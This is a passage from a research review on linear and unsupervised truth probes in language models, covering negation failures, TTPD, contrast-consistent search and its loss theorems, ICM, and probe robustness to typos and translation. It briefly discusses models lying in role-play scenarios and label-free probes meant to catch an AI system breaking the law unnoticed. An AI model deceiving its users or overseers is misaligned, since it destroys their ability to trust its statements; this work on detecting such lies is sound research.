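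This may explain why adding negated sentences helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. They added 550 to roughly 16,000 affirmative ones, so q was about 0.03, and t_P would have kept more than nine-tenths of its weight. The formula is only a rough guide here, because their probe was a neural network, which could in principle have learned to treat affirmative and negated sentences differently.

Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier, TTPD, on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences. It first estimates t_G by least squares, then uses logistic regression to find a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated sentences. Each sentence gets one score for truth and one for polarity. The classifier multiplies the truth score by the square root of the number of tokens, because truth scores tend to shrink as sentences get longer. A final logistic regression uses both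 scores to classify the sentence as true or false. Including the polarity score allows slightly different thresholds for affirmative and negated sentences.

They compared TTPD with ordinary logistic regression, which they also trained on both polarities.

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and negated sentences on a new topic | 93.9% | 94.5% |
| Sentences joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% |
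| Truthful and untruthful replies in role-play | 95% | 79% |

On new topics, ordinary logistic regression did just as well as TTPD, so the repair for negation seems to come mainly from the balanced training data. TTPD did better on material that differed more from the training set.

The role-play result rests on fairly few cases. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct played characters such as an estate agent trying to sell a house with termites, and one of the researchers sorted its 208 replies by hand. Of these, 49 were clear lies and 55 were clearly truthful, and the table covers only these 104. TTPD identified about 90% of the lies and logistic regression 57%, with large variation between training runs. The NeurIPS version of *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports 94% accuracy both for factual statements and for lies in such scenarios.

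A training set balanced for negation can still contain other cues that a probe might learn. When Bürger and colleagues removed t_G and t_P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false sentences about cities. They infer that models also have features that correlate with truth only within a single topic, so they trained on equal numbers of sentences from each topic.

### The model or the probe

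*Probing the Geometry of Truth* argues instead that success on negation depends mainly on how capable the language model is, and that simple probes suffice when the model represents truth consistently. Its researchers trained three kinds of linear probe and a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's on affirmative sentences from each of six topics, then tested them on negated sentences about the same facts. The table gives the number of topics on which the probes succeeded.

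| Language model | Topics passed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned version | 6 |

From the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards, the four kinds of probe differed very little. To check that the probes were not creating the pattern themselves, the researchers replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. The AUROC on affirmative sentences about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

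However, a probe needed only an AUROC above 0.5 to pass a topic, so one that ranked 45% of true–false pairs in the wrong order would have passed. Passing means that the systematic reversal is gone, but the probe may still be too inaccurate to rely on.

The choice of layer also complicates the comparison. For each model, the researchers used the layer where true and false sentences were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. The derivation predicts an AUROC near 0.5 there, so some topics could easily have either passed or failed. The model's score of four out of six may reflect the choice of layer 12 as much as the model's capability. For Llama-2-7B, true and false sentences were hardly separated at any layer on most topics, so the evidence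 for a weakness in the model is stronger.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) holds model size fixed by comparing the same models before and after *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example dialogues. The models were OLMo 2, with 7 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 billion, both of them open. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements about geography ranked negated ones in reverse before fine-tuning and in the right order afterwards. The AUROC, converted from Laubrock's measure, rose from about 0.18 to 0.69 in OLMo 2 and from about 0.16 to 0.98 in Apertus. Probes trained on negated statements separated true from false ones perfectly at both stages. The models therefore already represented the truth of negated statements before fine-tuning, even though probes trained on affirmative statements misread it.

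Laubrock's result supports the view that the language model matters, but shows that size is only one factor. It also makes the early-layer account less general, because Laubrock read most of these activations about two-thirds of the way through the network, well past the point where the reversal had disappeared in the instruction-tuned model that Poulis and colleagues studied in most detail. LLaMA 30b, the model behind Levinstein and Herrmann's results, was not instruction-tuned either, which may help explain why its probes failed near the end of the network. Fine-tuning does not always prevent the failure, since the chat version of Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics.

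The two diagnoses are compatible. The relative length of t_G and t_P depends on the model and layer, while the training data determine how much of t_P enters the probe. A researcher can avoid the reversal by choosing a model and layer where t_P is short, or by training on both affirmative and negated statements. Balanced training is safer because it does not require knowing the lengths in advance.

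### Conjunction, counting and arithmetic

A probe that handles "not" may still fail on other kinds of sentence. TTPD is 75% accurate on sentences with "and" or "or", which is well above the 50% expected from guessing but almost 19 points below its score on simple sentences. Some of the loss may come from a badly placed threshold, since Bürger and colleagues note that different types of sentence need different thresholds. They also found that adding "and" and "or" sentences to the training data improved the separation between true and false only marginally.

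Conjunctions look easier when researchers use AUROC, which avoids the threshold problem. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on simple affirmative and negated sentences scored above 0.5 for both "and" and "or" on all six topics in Llama-3.1-8B, and did better with "and" than with "or" on three of them. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained only on affirmative city sentences transferred well to pairs of such sentences joined by "and", at least in later layers.

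Poulis and colleagues then made the sentences harder in small steps, keeping the same cities so that the facts stayed familiar. They did the same with arithmetic.

| Task | What the sentence claims |
|---|---|
| F0 | One city is in a country |
| F1 | One city is not in a country |
| F2 | Two claims like F0, joined by "and" |
| F3 | Exactly so many of two listed cities are in a country |
| F4 | Exactly so many of five listed cities are in a country |
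| F5 | Exactly so many of six listed cities are in one country, and so many in another |
| A1, A2, A3 | The result of a calculation with one, two or three operations |

In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained and tested on the same task were almost perfect for F0 to F3, but the AUROC fell to about 0.8 for F4. Poulis and colleagues tried lists of intermediate length and found that most of the drop occurred between two cities and three. They suspect that counting becomes necessary at three, because with two cities a model can just check whether both are in the country.

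Probes did even worse when transferred to a harder task. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 reached 0.82. Some information about truth was therefore linearly encoded in F4, but along a direction that training on F3 did not find. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic problems with one operation did well on those problems but much worse on problems with two or three, and probes trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three. Yet at layer 25, a probe trained on single operations such as 37 + 15 = 52 had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the city tasks F0 to F2, so a truth direction can transfer from arithmetic to geography even when it fails on slightly longer arithmetic problems.

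These failures are harder to interpret as evidence about belief than the failure on negation. A model that knows where Paris is has the information it needs to judge "Paris is not in France". But it may not have worked out (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) by the time it reaches the full stop, and then it has no belief about the result for a probe to detect. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so we can't tell from their results how often this happened. Their harder sentences were also longer, which they acknowledge could explain part of the decline.

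### Asking the model to judge

Bürger and colleagues trained all their probes on activations from bare statements, with no request to assess them. Poulis and colleagues added a request by putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. This changed the truth direction considerably. For the simple city tasks, the directions learned with and without the request were almost perpendicular in many layers. A probe trained on bare statements could therefore lose much of its accuracy at certain layers when the same statements came with the request.

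Differently worded requests gave similar directions, and adding a request helped some probes transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on two-operation calculations transferred poorly to the city tasks when the sentences stood alone, but their average AUROC was 0.96 when both training and test sentences came with a request. These probes still transferred poorly to the longer counting tasks. In the Gemma models, requests mainly helped probes trained on counting and tested on simple city sentences.

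Extra words alone do not explain the change. A meaningless phrase of the same length, "Green table running bright", altered the direction less and did not produce the same pattern of transfer. When Poulis and colleagues kept "Is the following correct?" but removed "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for bare sentences. Removing that cue also moved the probe from the position where the model was about to reply to the statement's own full stop. At the reply position, a probe may be detecting the answer the model is preparing to give, which need not match the assessment the model stored while processing the statement.

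## Probes trained without labels

*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) trains a probe without truth labels, so researchers can train it on sentences they could not label themselves. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues gave the probe pairs of opposite answers and required only that its scores on each pair behave like the probabilities of a claim and its denial. They hoped to recover what a model has learned about the world even when it outputs falsehoods, such as common misconceptions or errors that human raters fail to notice.

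The method relies on the assumption that few features other than truth would meet this requirement. Most later work has counted against that assumption.

### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a *contrast pair*, two inputs that differ only in the answer they assert. For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" is x⁺ and "Are cats mammals? No" is x⁻. A sentence and its negation also form a contrast pair. The researcher runs both inputs through the model and saves their last-token activations.

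The answers in each pair differ in their final word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the final word, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". Suppose that, along some direction, "Yes" adds 10 and "No" subtracts 10, while truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1. For "Are cats mammals?" the "Yes" and "No" activations are 11 and −11, and for "Are cats reptiles?" they are 9 and −9. The group averages are 10 and −10. Subtracting them leaves 1 and −1 for mammals, and −1 and 1 for reptiles, so only the effect of truth remains.

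A probe, usually a linear one, then gives each adjusted activation a score p between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every input 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes the lower score towards 0. The probe's answer is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and a value above 0.5 counts as "yes".

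Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the confidence loss favors extreme scores, however confident the model itself is. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. A CCS probe can therefore show at most which side a model takes, not how confident the model is.

Neither loss determines which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both readings and kept the one with the higher accuracy on the test set. This step uses labels, and it ensures that accuracy cannot fall below 50%. They also sketched a way to choose without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one must be true and the other false, so their conjunction must be false, and the side it falls on is the false side. This works only if the probe handles "and" correctly, which probes trained on simple sentences do not always do.

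### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, identifying the topic of a text and answering questions about a passage. The averages below leave out one model, T0, because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets. "Asking" means comparing the probabilities of the two answers, with the threshold set so that each is chosen half the time.

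| Method | Average of five models | GPT-J | UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 67.2% | 56.0% | 80.4% |
| CCS | 71.2% | 61.7% | 82.1% |
| Top principal component | 70.1% | 60.8% | 78.8% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% | 78.1% | 89.8% |

CCS was somewhat more accurate than asking the models directly, and its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. It did worst on GPT-J, the only one of the six models with the same left-to-right design as the Llama models.

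The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with absurd answers, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. In UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like a model that knows the answer but gives a different one. However, the prefix did not mislead most of the other models, and prefixes with correct answers had much the same effect as those with absurd ones. Burns and colleagues concede that the prefix may have lowered accuracy simply because it was unusual.

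The third row of the table gives the result for the *top principal component* of the differences between the two activations in each pair, which is the direction along which those differences vary most. Finding this direction involves no consistency condition, yet it did almost as well as CCS. This raises the question of how much the consistency condition contributes to CCS's performance.

### Zero loss at chance accuracy

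A probe that gives 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one has zero loss, whether or not the affirmative sentences are true. For "The earth orbits the sun" and its negation, the consistency loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the confidence loss is min{1, 0}² = 0.

| Probe | "The earth orbits the sun." / negation | "Rome is a country." / negation | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
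| Tracks truth | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Detects negation | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 | None |

The negation detector has a perfect loss, but if half the affirmative sentences are true, it is no more accurate than guessing. Subtracting the group averages should prevent this solution.

Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, pairing sentences about science and companies with the negated versions on which their supervised probes had failed. The losses were low, but accuracy ranged from 50% to 57% across training runs. The table shows their results for three late layers.

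| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average score, affirmative | Average score, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 0.502 | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 0.568 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 0.552 | 0.968 | 0.035 |

At layers 56 and 60, the probes had learned to detect negation. At layer 52, they reached a low loss in some other way that was also unrelated to truth.

Subtracting the averages rules out the pure form of this solution for a linear probe. The weighted sums then have the same average in both groups of training sentences, so they cannot all be positive in one group and all negative in the other. But the figures in the table come from a neural network with a hidden layer of 100 units, which can use other differences between the groups, such as the shapes of their distributions. Levinstein and Herrmann say that the other variants they tried gave similar results, but they do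 not report separate figures for linear probes.

Linear CCS probes can work on simple facts. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained them at the middle layer of Llama-2-7B and reached 99% on sentences about cities and 99% to 100% on Spanish vocabulary. CCS therefore does not always learn to detect negation as it did on LLaMA 30b. The LLaMA 30b failure still shows that a low loss is no evidence of success, and a researcher without labels has no other score to check.

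### Two theorems about the loss

Negation is only one of many features that fit the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions fits it perfectly. Let h(q) be 1 or 0 for each question q, according to any rule at all, even a coin toss. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

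The scores sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both losses are 0. The probe's averaged answer equals h(q). If the coin comes up tails for "Are cats mammals?", the probe outputs "no" and its loss is still 0.

The other theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any way of sorting the questions into "yes" and "no", another probe has the same loss and produces that sorting. This new probe replaces both scores p with 1 − p on every question where the original probe disagrees with the desired sorting. For example, if the original scores are 0.9 and 0.2, which count as "yes", the new scores are 0.1 and 0.8, which count as "no". The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases.

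This theorem requires a small correction to the confidence loss. The original loss rewards only scores near 0, so in the example above it would be 0.04 before the change and 0.01 after it. Farquhar and colleagues instead square the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.01 both times.

The theorems prove that such probes exist, but they don't prove that training finds them. A linear probe may be unable to express a given rule, and σ never quite reaches 0 or 1. The first limit may be weak on the training data, since a linear probe can usually fit almost any evenly split labelling of a few hundred pairs in a space of several thousand dimensions. Which rule the probe learns, and whether that rule carries over to new questions, depends on the activations, the prompt and the training procedure. The theorems remove the theoretical reason to expect the probe to learn truth,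 so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS by adding distractions to the prompts. They used three models, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and trained each probe from 50 random starting points. For comparison, they also ran two simpler methods, principal component analysis (using the top component) and k-means clustering, on the differences between paired activations.

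With ordinary prompts about film reviews, all three methods distinguished positive from negative reviews well in Chinchilla. When researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompts, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. The two simpler methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

CCS can learn to detect the added word only in combination with the answer word, because both members of a pair contain the same added word. A probe that responded to "Banana" alone would give them equal scores and fail the consistency condition. The probe must instead score "positive" above "negative" when the prompt ends in "Banana" and below it when the prompt ends in "Shed". Subtracting the average for each answer word does not remove such combinations, and it should not, because truth also depends on the combination of the answer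 word and the question.

A more realistic version included the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copies, then added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the sentiment of the review. However, the probes may not have been detecting her opinion itself. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe would get the same results by detecting whether the answer word matched the word Alice had used.

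The next experiment removed the explicit opinion. Its prompt included examples of Alice identifying the topics of short texts, always correctly except when the topic was a company, and described her as disliking capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did relatively well on other topics. Probes based on the top principal component and k-means mostly gave the correct answer.

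The last experiment changed only the instructions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, probe accuracy on Chinchilla improved when the prompt included instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid myths. Accuracy also improved when the prompt presented the answers as those of a Professor Smith who had received these instructions. Farquhar and colleagues regard such instructions as irrelevant to what the model knows. That is a little too strict, because asking a model to assess a statement can change whether it evaluates the statement. But without labels, a researcher has no principled way to choose between the prompts.

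These effects varied by model. Probes on the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL were less affected by "Banana" and "Shed", followed Alice's opinion only when it was repeated several times, and remained accurate when her opinion was only implied. Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the correct answers, but the unsupervised methods had picked out something more prominent.

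### Why prominent features win

Schouten and Bloem traced this preference to the confidence loss. To move a score towards 0 or 1, a linear probe needs a large weighted sum, which it can get most easily along directions in which the activations vary a lot. They trained probes with each loss alone on five datasets where full CCS worked. Average accuracy was 81% to 100% with only the confidence loss and 60% to 70% with only the consistency loss. The consistency loss, which was supposed to single out truth, contributes little to CCS's accuracy, which fits the good results of the top principal component.

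They replaced the two losses with a direct calculation. For a direction n of length 1, the score is

S(n) = −2 Σ (n · x⁺)(n · x⁻),

where the sum runs over all the pairs, after subtracting the group averages. The score is high when the two members of a pair lie far out on opposite sides. The calculation needs no random starting point, and it produces a ranked list of directions instead of a single probe. If one score stands far above the rest, the pairs probably isolate a single feature. If several are high, the pairs differ in more than one way.

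The list is useful on COPA, a dataset of everyday causes and effects. In one item, a host serves dinner to his guests, and the choices are that they were gracious or that they went hungry. CCS averaged 59% on this dataset. The highest-ranked direction separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones, and the next one identified the correct answer 70% of the time. The model represented which answer was correct, but less prominently than which was more pleasant.

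Schouten and Bloem also applied the method to affirmative and negated sentences about cities. The top direction separated true sentences from false ones. The second separated them by whether they would be true with any "not" removed, as the polarity-sensitive direction of Bürger and colleagues does. The third separated affirmative sentences from negated ones. The method can therefore recover, without labels, the structure behind supervised probes' failures on negation, but a researcher must still look at examples to identify each direction.

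Choosing different pairs can also change what CCS finds. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) used CCS to separate harmful statements from safe ones in 16 models. In one dataset, "not" appeared about equally often in both groups, so detecting negation would not have been enough to separate them. Accuracy reached at least 75% in 28% of the layers of models with two billion parameters or more, and in 1.6% of the layers of smaller models. Because the safe statements included value judgements as well as facts, this is evidence that CCS can distinguish harmful claims from safe ones, but not that it measures belief in them.

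### Coherence does not single out truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the problem would remain even if CCS found perfectly coherent scores. Take any statement x and any property P, such as being commonly believed. Every probability function satisfies

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1,

because "not-x or not-P" is simply the denial of "x and P". Scores for "true and commonly believed" can therefore sum to 1 with the scores for its denial, just as scores for "true" can.

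The identity alone doesn't show that CCS would accept this proxy, because CCS pairs x with the negation of x, not with the denial of "x and P". Suppose that few people know Antarctica is a desert. "Antarctica is a desert" is then true but not commonly believed, and "Antarctica is not a desert" is false. A probe that scored both sentences for "true and commonly believed" would give each 0, for a consistency loss of 1. CCS can therefore penalise this proxy if the data include enough truths that are not commonly believed.

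Levinstein and Herrmann's other example, "most people believe this", is stronger because, like truth, it flips when a sentence is negated. More generally, a consistent but false account of the world can satisfy every law of probability. In a novel that places Paris in Italy, for example, "Paris is in Italy" is true, its negation is false, and conjunctions behave as they should. Logical tests can rule out scores that fit no possible world, but they can't show whether the remaining scores fit the actual one.

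### Better normalisation and more constraints

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better way of adjusting the activations might have prevented their probes from detecting the negations. One candidate is Cluster-Norm, a 2024 method. Schouten and Bloem describe it as sorting the activations into clusters, then adjusting the average and spread within each one. If prompts containing "Banana" and "Shed" fall into separate clusters, the adjustment should remove much of the difference between them. Cluster-Norm improved the accuracy of CCS in several settings. But a distracting feature does not always form its own clusters, and removing every prominent feature could remove truth as well.

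Burns and colleagues suggested adding more consistency conditions. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because representing what other people believe would help a model predict human writing. The beliefs of a political group or a famous person may satisfy the added conditions about as well as the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues also discuss Burns's reply that only a few features would satisfy the conditions, so researchers could list them and work out which is the model's knowledge. They expect the list to be long, since the internet contains text by people with many outlooks.

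A successor to CCS relies on a different kind of coherence. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that a model finds easy to predict from one another. Their method, ICM, chooses the labels y for a set of examples x to maximise

U = α Σ log P(y | x, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two terms. A contradiction might be marking two different answers to one arithmetic problem as correct. They then train the model on the labels it has produced.

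| Test | CCS | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions to school maths problems | 67% | 77% |
| TruthfulQA | 63% | 91% |
| More helpful and harmless of two replies | 53% | 68% |

These are large gains, although they come from comparing a trained model with a small probe. The TruthfulQA result is also evidence against the worry about popular belief, because labels that followed common misconceptions would have scored badly on that benchmark. Wen and colleagues could not check whether the models had seen the benchmark during training.

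Explicit logic contributed little to ICM's best results. Removing the penalty for contradictions lowered accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, though when comparing replies, ICM then nearly always gave every example the same label. ICM also needs the right concept to be prominent. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. Coherence could not have revealed that preference, because nothing in the task indicated it.

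### Stress tests on newer models

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS, principal components and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1. In maths problems, saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Distractions that were probably more prominent to the model reduced accuracy more.

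Their test on political statements is closer to how someone might use such a probe. It used statements from a fact-checking website, labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method's predictions matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exception was a group of methods that combined many principal components. Training a probe on labelled comparisons of numbers did not solve the problem.

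Performance also depended on the choice of training examples. CCS did much worse when all the maths solutions in its training set were correct, but as well as usual or better when all were incorrect. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, no label-free method separated safe commands from malicious ones with an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on labelled number comparisons reached 0.87 in the larger Llama model.

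Canavan and colleagues also mixed the maths solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give the maths solutions extreme scores and the political claims scores near the middle, so nearly all the variation would come from the maths. If the two sets of scores were equally spread out, the maths would account for 50% of the variation. None of the methods that used no labels for the task reached 60%.

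They tried Cluster-Norm and various ways of combining probes, but none fixed these problems reliably. CCS and related methods remain useful for finding features that distinguish contrast pairs, provided that someone then works out what those features represent. This is hardest to do in the applications that motivated the method. If researchers used a label-free probe to detect an AI system breaking the law in ways people would not notice, they would have no correct answers to check the probe against, and might not realize it was tracking something else.

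## Typos, translation, chat format and new datasets

Misspelling a word in a sentence, translating the sentence or adding a few lines of small talk after it doesn't change whether it is true, so a good measure of belief should give the same result before and after these changes. Probes and elicited answers both often fail this test. A probe's failure means different things depending on whether the researcher applied an existing probe to the altered text or trained a new one on it.

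### Transferring a probe and retraining it

A researcher can *transfer* a probe trained on ordinary sentences by applying it unchanged to altered ones, or *retrain* it by fitting new weights to sentences altered in the same way.

A made-up example in which each activation has two numbers shows the difference. Suppose the activations for true and false sentences scatter randomly around the points below, by about 0.5 in each direction, and the original probe uses only the first number.

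| Sentences | True | False | Transferred probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | Works | Works |
| Altered, direction turned | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | Fails | Works |
| Altered, difference shrunk | (0.1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | Fails | Fails |

A probe must transfer to be useful on unfamiliar text. But when a transferred probe fails, the model may still separate true statements from false ones along another direction. Retraining the probe on that text tests whether it does.

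Most of the negation failures in earlier sections occurred when probes trained on the original sentences were tested on negated ones. To check this, Haller and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes on negated sentences, and the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was about the same as for the originals. They conclude that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the trained probe, not from the model's representation. P(True), which has no probe to retrain, did perform worse on the negated sentences.

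### Retrained probes on altered sentences

Haller and colleagues used the same approach to test whether a model's representation of truth survives five kinds of superficial change to the sentences.

| Alteration | How they made it |
|---|---|
| Typos | One to five random insertions, deletions or substitutions of characters |
| Punctuation noise | A stray mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters |
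| Unusual word order | A program that imitates Yoda from *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have" |
| Translation | Machine translation into French and Spanish |
| Negation | A program that negates the sentence and so flips its label |

They applied these to Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences and to question-and-answer pairs from the benchmarks MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), OpenBookQA (questions that need some reasoning) and TruthfulQA. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a linear probe, Azaria and Mitchell's neural network and P(True), and trained more than 2,000 probes.

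To put the alterations on a common scale, they measured how unfamiliar each version of the text was to the model. Their measure was *perplexity*, which for a text of N tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)).

A sentence has a perplexity of 10 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, and 50 if typos lower each probability to 1/50. Haller and colleagues fitted a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity, so a steeper downward slope means a less robust measurement.

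For Llama-3.1-8B on the simple true and false sentences, all three measurements started at an AUROC of 0.96 or more and declined as perplexity rose. The slopes were −0.43 and −0.46 for the two kinds of probe and −0.64 for P(True). The paper's main text and appendix differ on which probe had which slope; the table below follows the appendix. The nonlinear probe's AUROC also declined on the other datasets, most steeply on MMLU, with a slope of −1.76.

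| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |

Larger models did not have more robust representations by this measure. The largest model had the steepest slopes for both probes in the table, although its P(True) degraded less than that of the smaller Llama models.

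The linear probe's slope for Gemma-3-4B was zero on all four datasets, with a standard error of zero, which looks more like a probe that learned nothing than a perfectly robust representation. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their size comparison for a similar reason. Its AUROC on the original sentences was only 0.59, so it had little room to fall.

The model's ignorance does not seem to explain the decline. Haller and colleagues looked at only the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in the usual multiple-choice format. The AUROC was higher on these questions, but it fell at least as fast, with a slope of −0.67 for the nonlinear probe compared with −0.53 on the full set. For P(True), the slopes were −0.67 and −0.59. Some correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, but the model answered most of the full set correctly, so guessing can account for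 only part of them.

The slopes differed a good deal between subjects. High-school world history and sociology started at similar AUROCs, 0.83 and 0.80, but their slopes were −2.04 and −0.57. The history questions were about ten times as long, and a stray mark every few characters damages a long passage more than a short one. Subjects with more familiar wording were not reliably more robust, so Haller and colleagues doubted that more training text alone would help.

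### What a retrained probe can and can't isolate

Haller and colleagues trained probes on text with typos, so a lack of typos in the training data can't explain the probes' errors. They infer that the model's knowledge is itself brittle, but several other explanations remain.

The alterations may have removed information from the sentences. A random typo can change an atomic number from 34 to 24, or damage the one name on which the answer depends, and no representation could then recover the original label reliably. Garg (2026) demonstrates this problem in *How High Is 0.6?*, using small models trained to combine the results of several noisy studies, a task for which the best possible prediction can be calculated. The probes predicted a number, so Garg scored them by R², the share of its variation that they explained. When the data became noisier, the probes' R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but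 the best possible R² from the same data also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probes recovered 78% of the range between what a few simple inputs could predict and the best possible score before the change, and 82% after it, so their lower R² was not evidence of a worse representation.

Haller and colleagues did not estimate such a ceiling. One way to do so would be to ask people who know the facts to judge the damaged sentences. If their accuracy also fell, that part of the decline would be due to the text rather than the model.

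The choice of layer may also have lowered the scores. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for the original sentences and kept it for the altered ones, though a model might need more layers to make sense of a garbled sentence. For most models they tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, so they skipped more than 40 between layer 28 and the eighth from last. That may be why its probes had such steep slopes while its P(True) declined slowly on the same sentences. A model needs some internal information about a misspelt sentence to judge it well, so a probe that misses this information is reading the wrong place or direction.

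Random typos also affect each activation differently, so a probe may need more examples to find the same direction. Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on the same number of sentences each time. Retraining on more sentences would show how much of the drop in performance comes from fitting the probe on too few examples.

Researchers use perplexity as a stand-in for unfamiliarity because they can't inspect most models' training data. They can inspect OLMo's, so Haller and colleagues counted how often six-token sequences from each version of the dataset appeared in its training text. The counts had a correlation of −0.69 with perplexity, and the AUROC fell as the text became less familiar by either measure. Translation, however, hardly raised perplexity but lowered the AUROC more than other alterations with similar perplexity did, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation.

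### Translation on a larger scale

Translation did much less damage to retrained probes in a later test. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, presented 1,500 claims in eight languages to eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages. In Arabic, the probe for the smallest Llama model reached 0.871, even though the model's own verdicts scored 0.523, close to chance.

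The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Ahmad and colleagues asked for a verdict and read the activation just before the model gave it, while Haller and colleagues read activations on statements alone. Poulis and colleagues found that such a request can change the truth direction considerably. The experiments also used different languages and models. Poor machine translation is a less likely explanation, because Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, judged it good enough for extending TruthfulQA to new languages. They also found that models' truthfulness varied less between languages than expected.

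Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether other languages merely rotate the representation. They used translated pairs of claims to calculate the rotation and shift that best mapped each language's activations onto the English ones, and used truth labels only to choose the layers. Applying this correction inside the models raised the average AUROC of the models' verdicts outside English from 0.823 to 0.859, compared with 0.870 in English. A rotation preserves distances and adds no information about individual claims, so the activations must already have contained information that the models were not using. This resembles the second row of the made-up example. A small real loss remained, since even the retrained probes did slightly worse outside English.

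### Rewording

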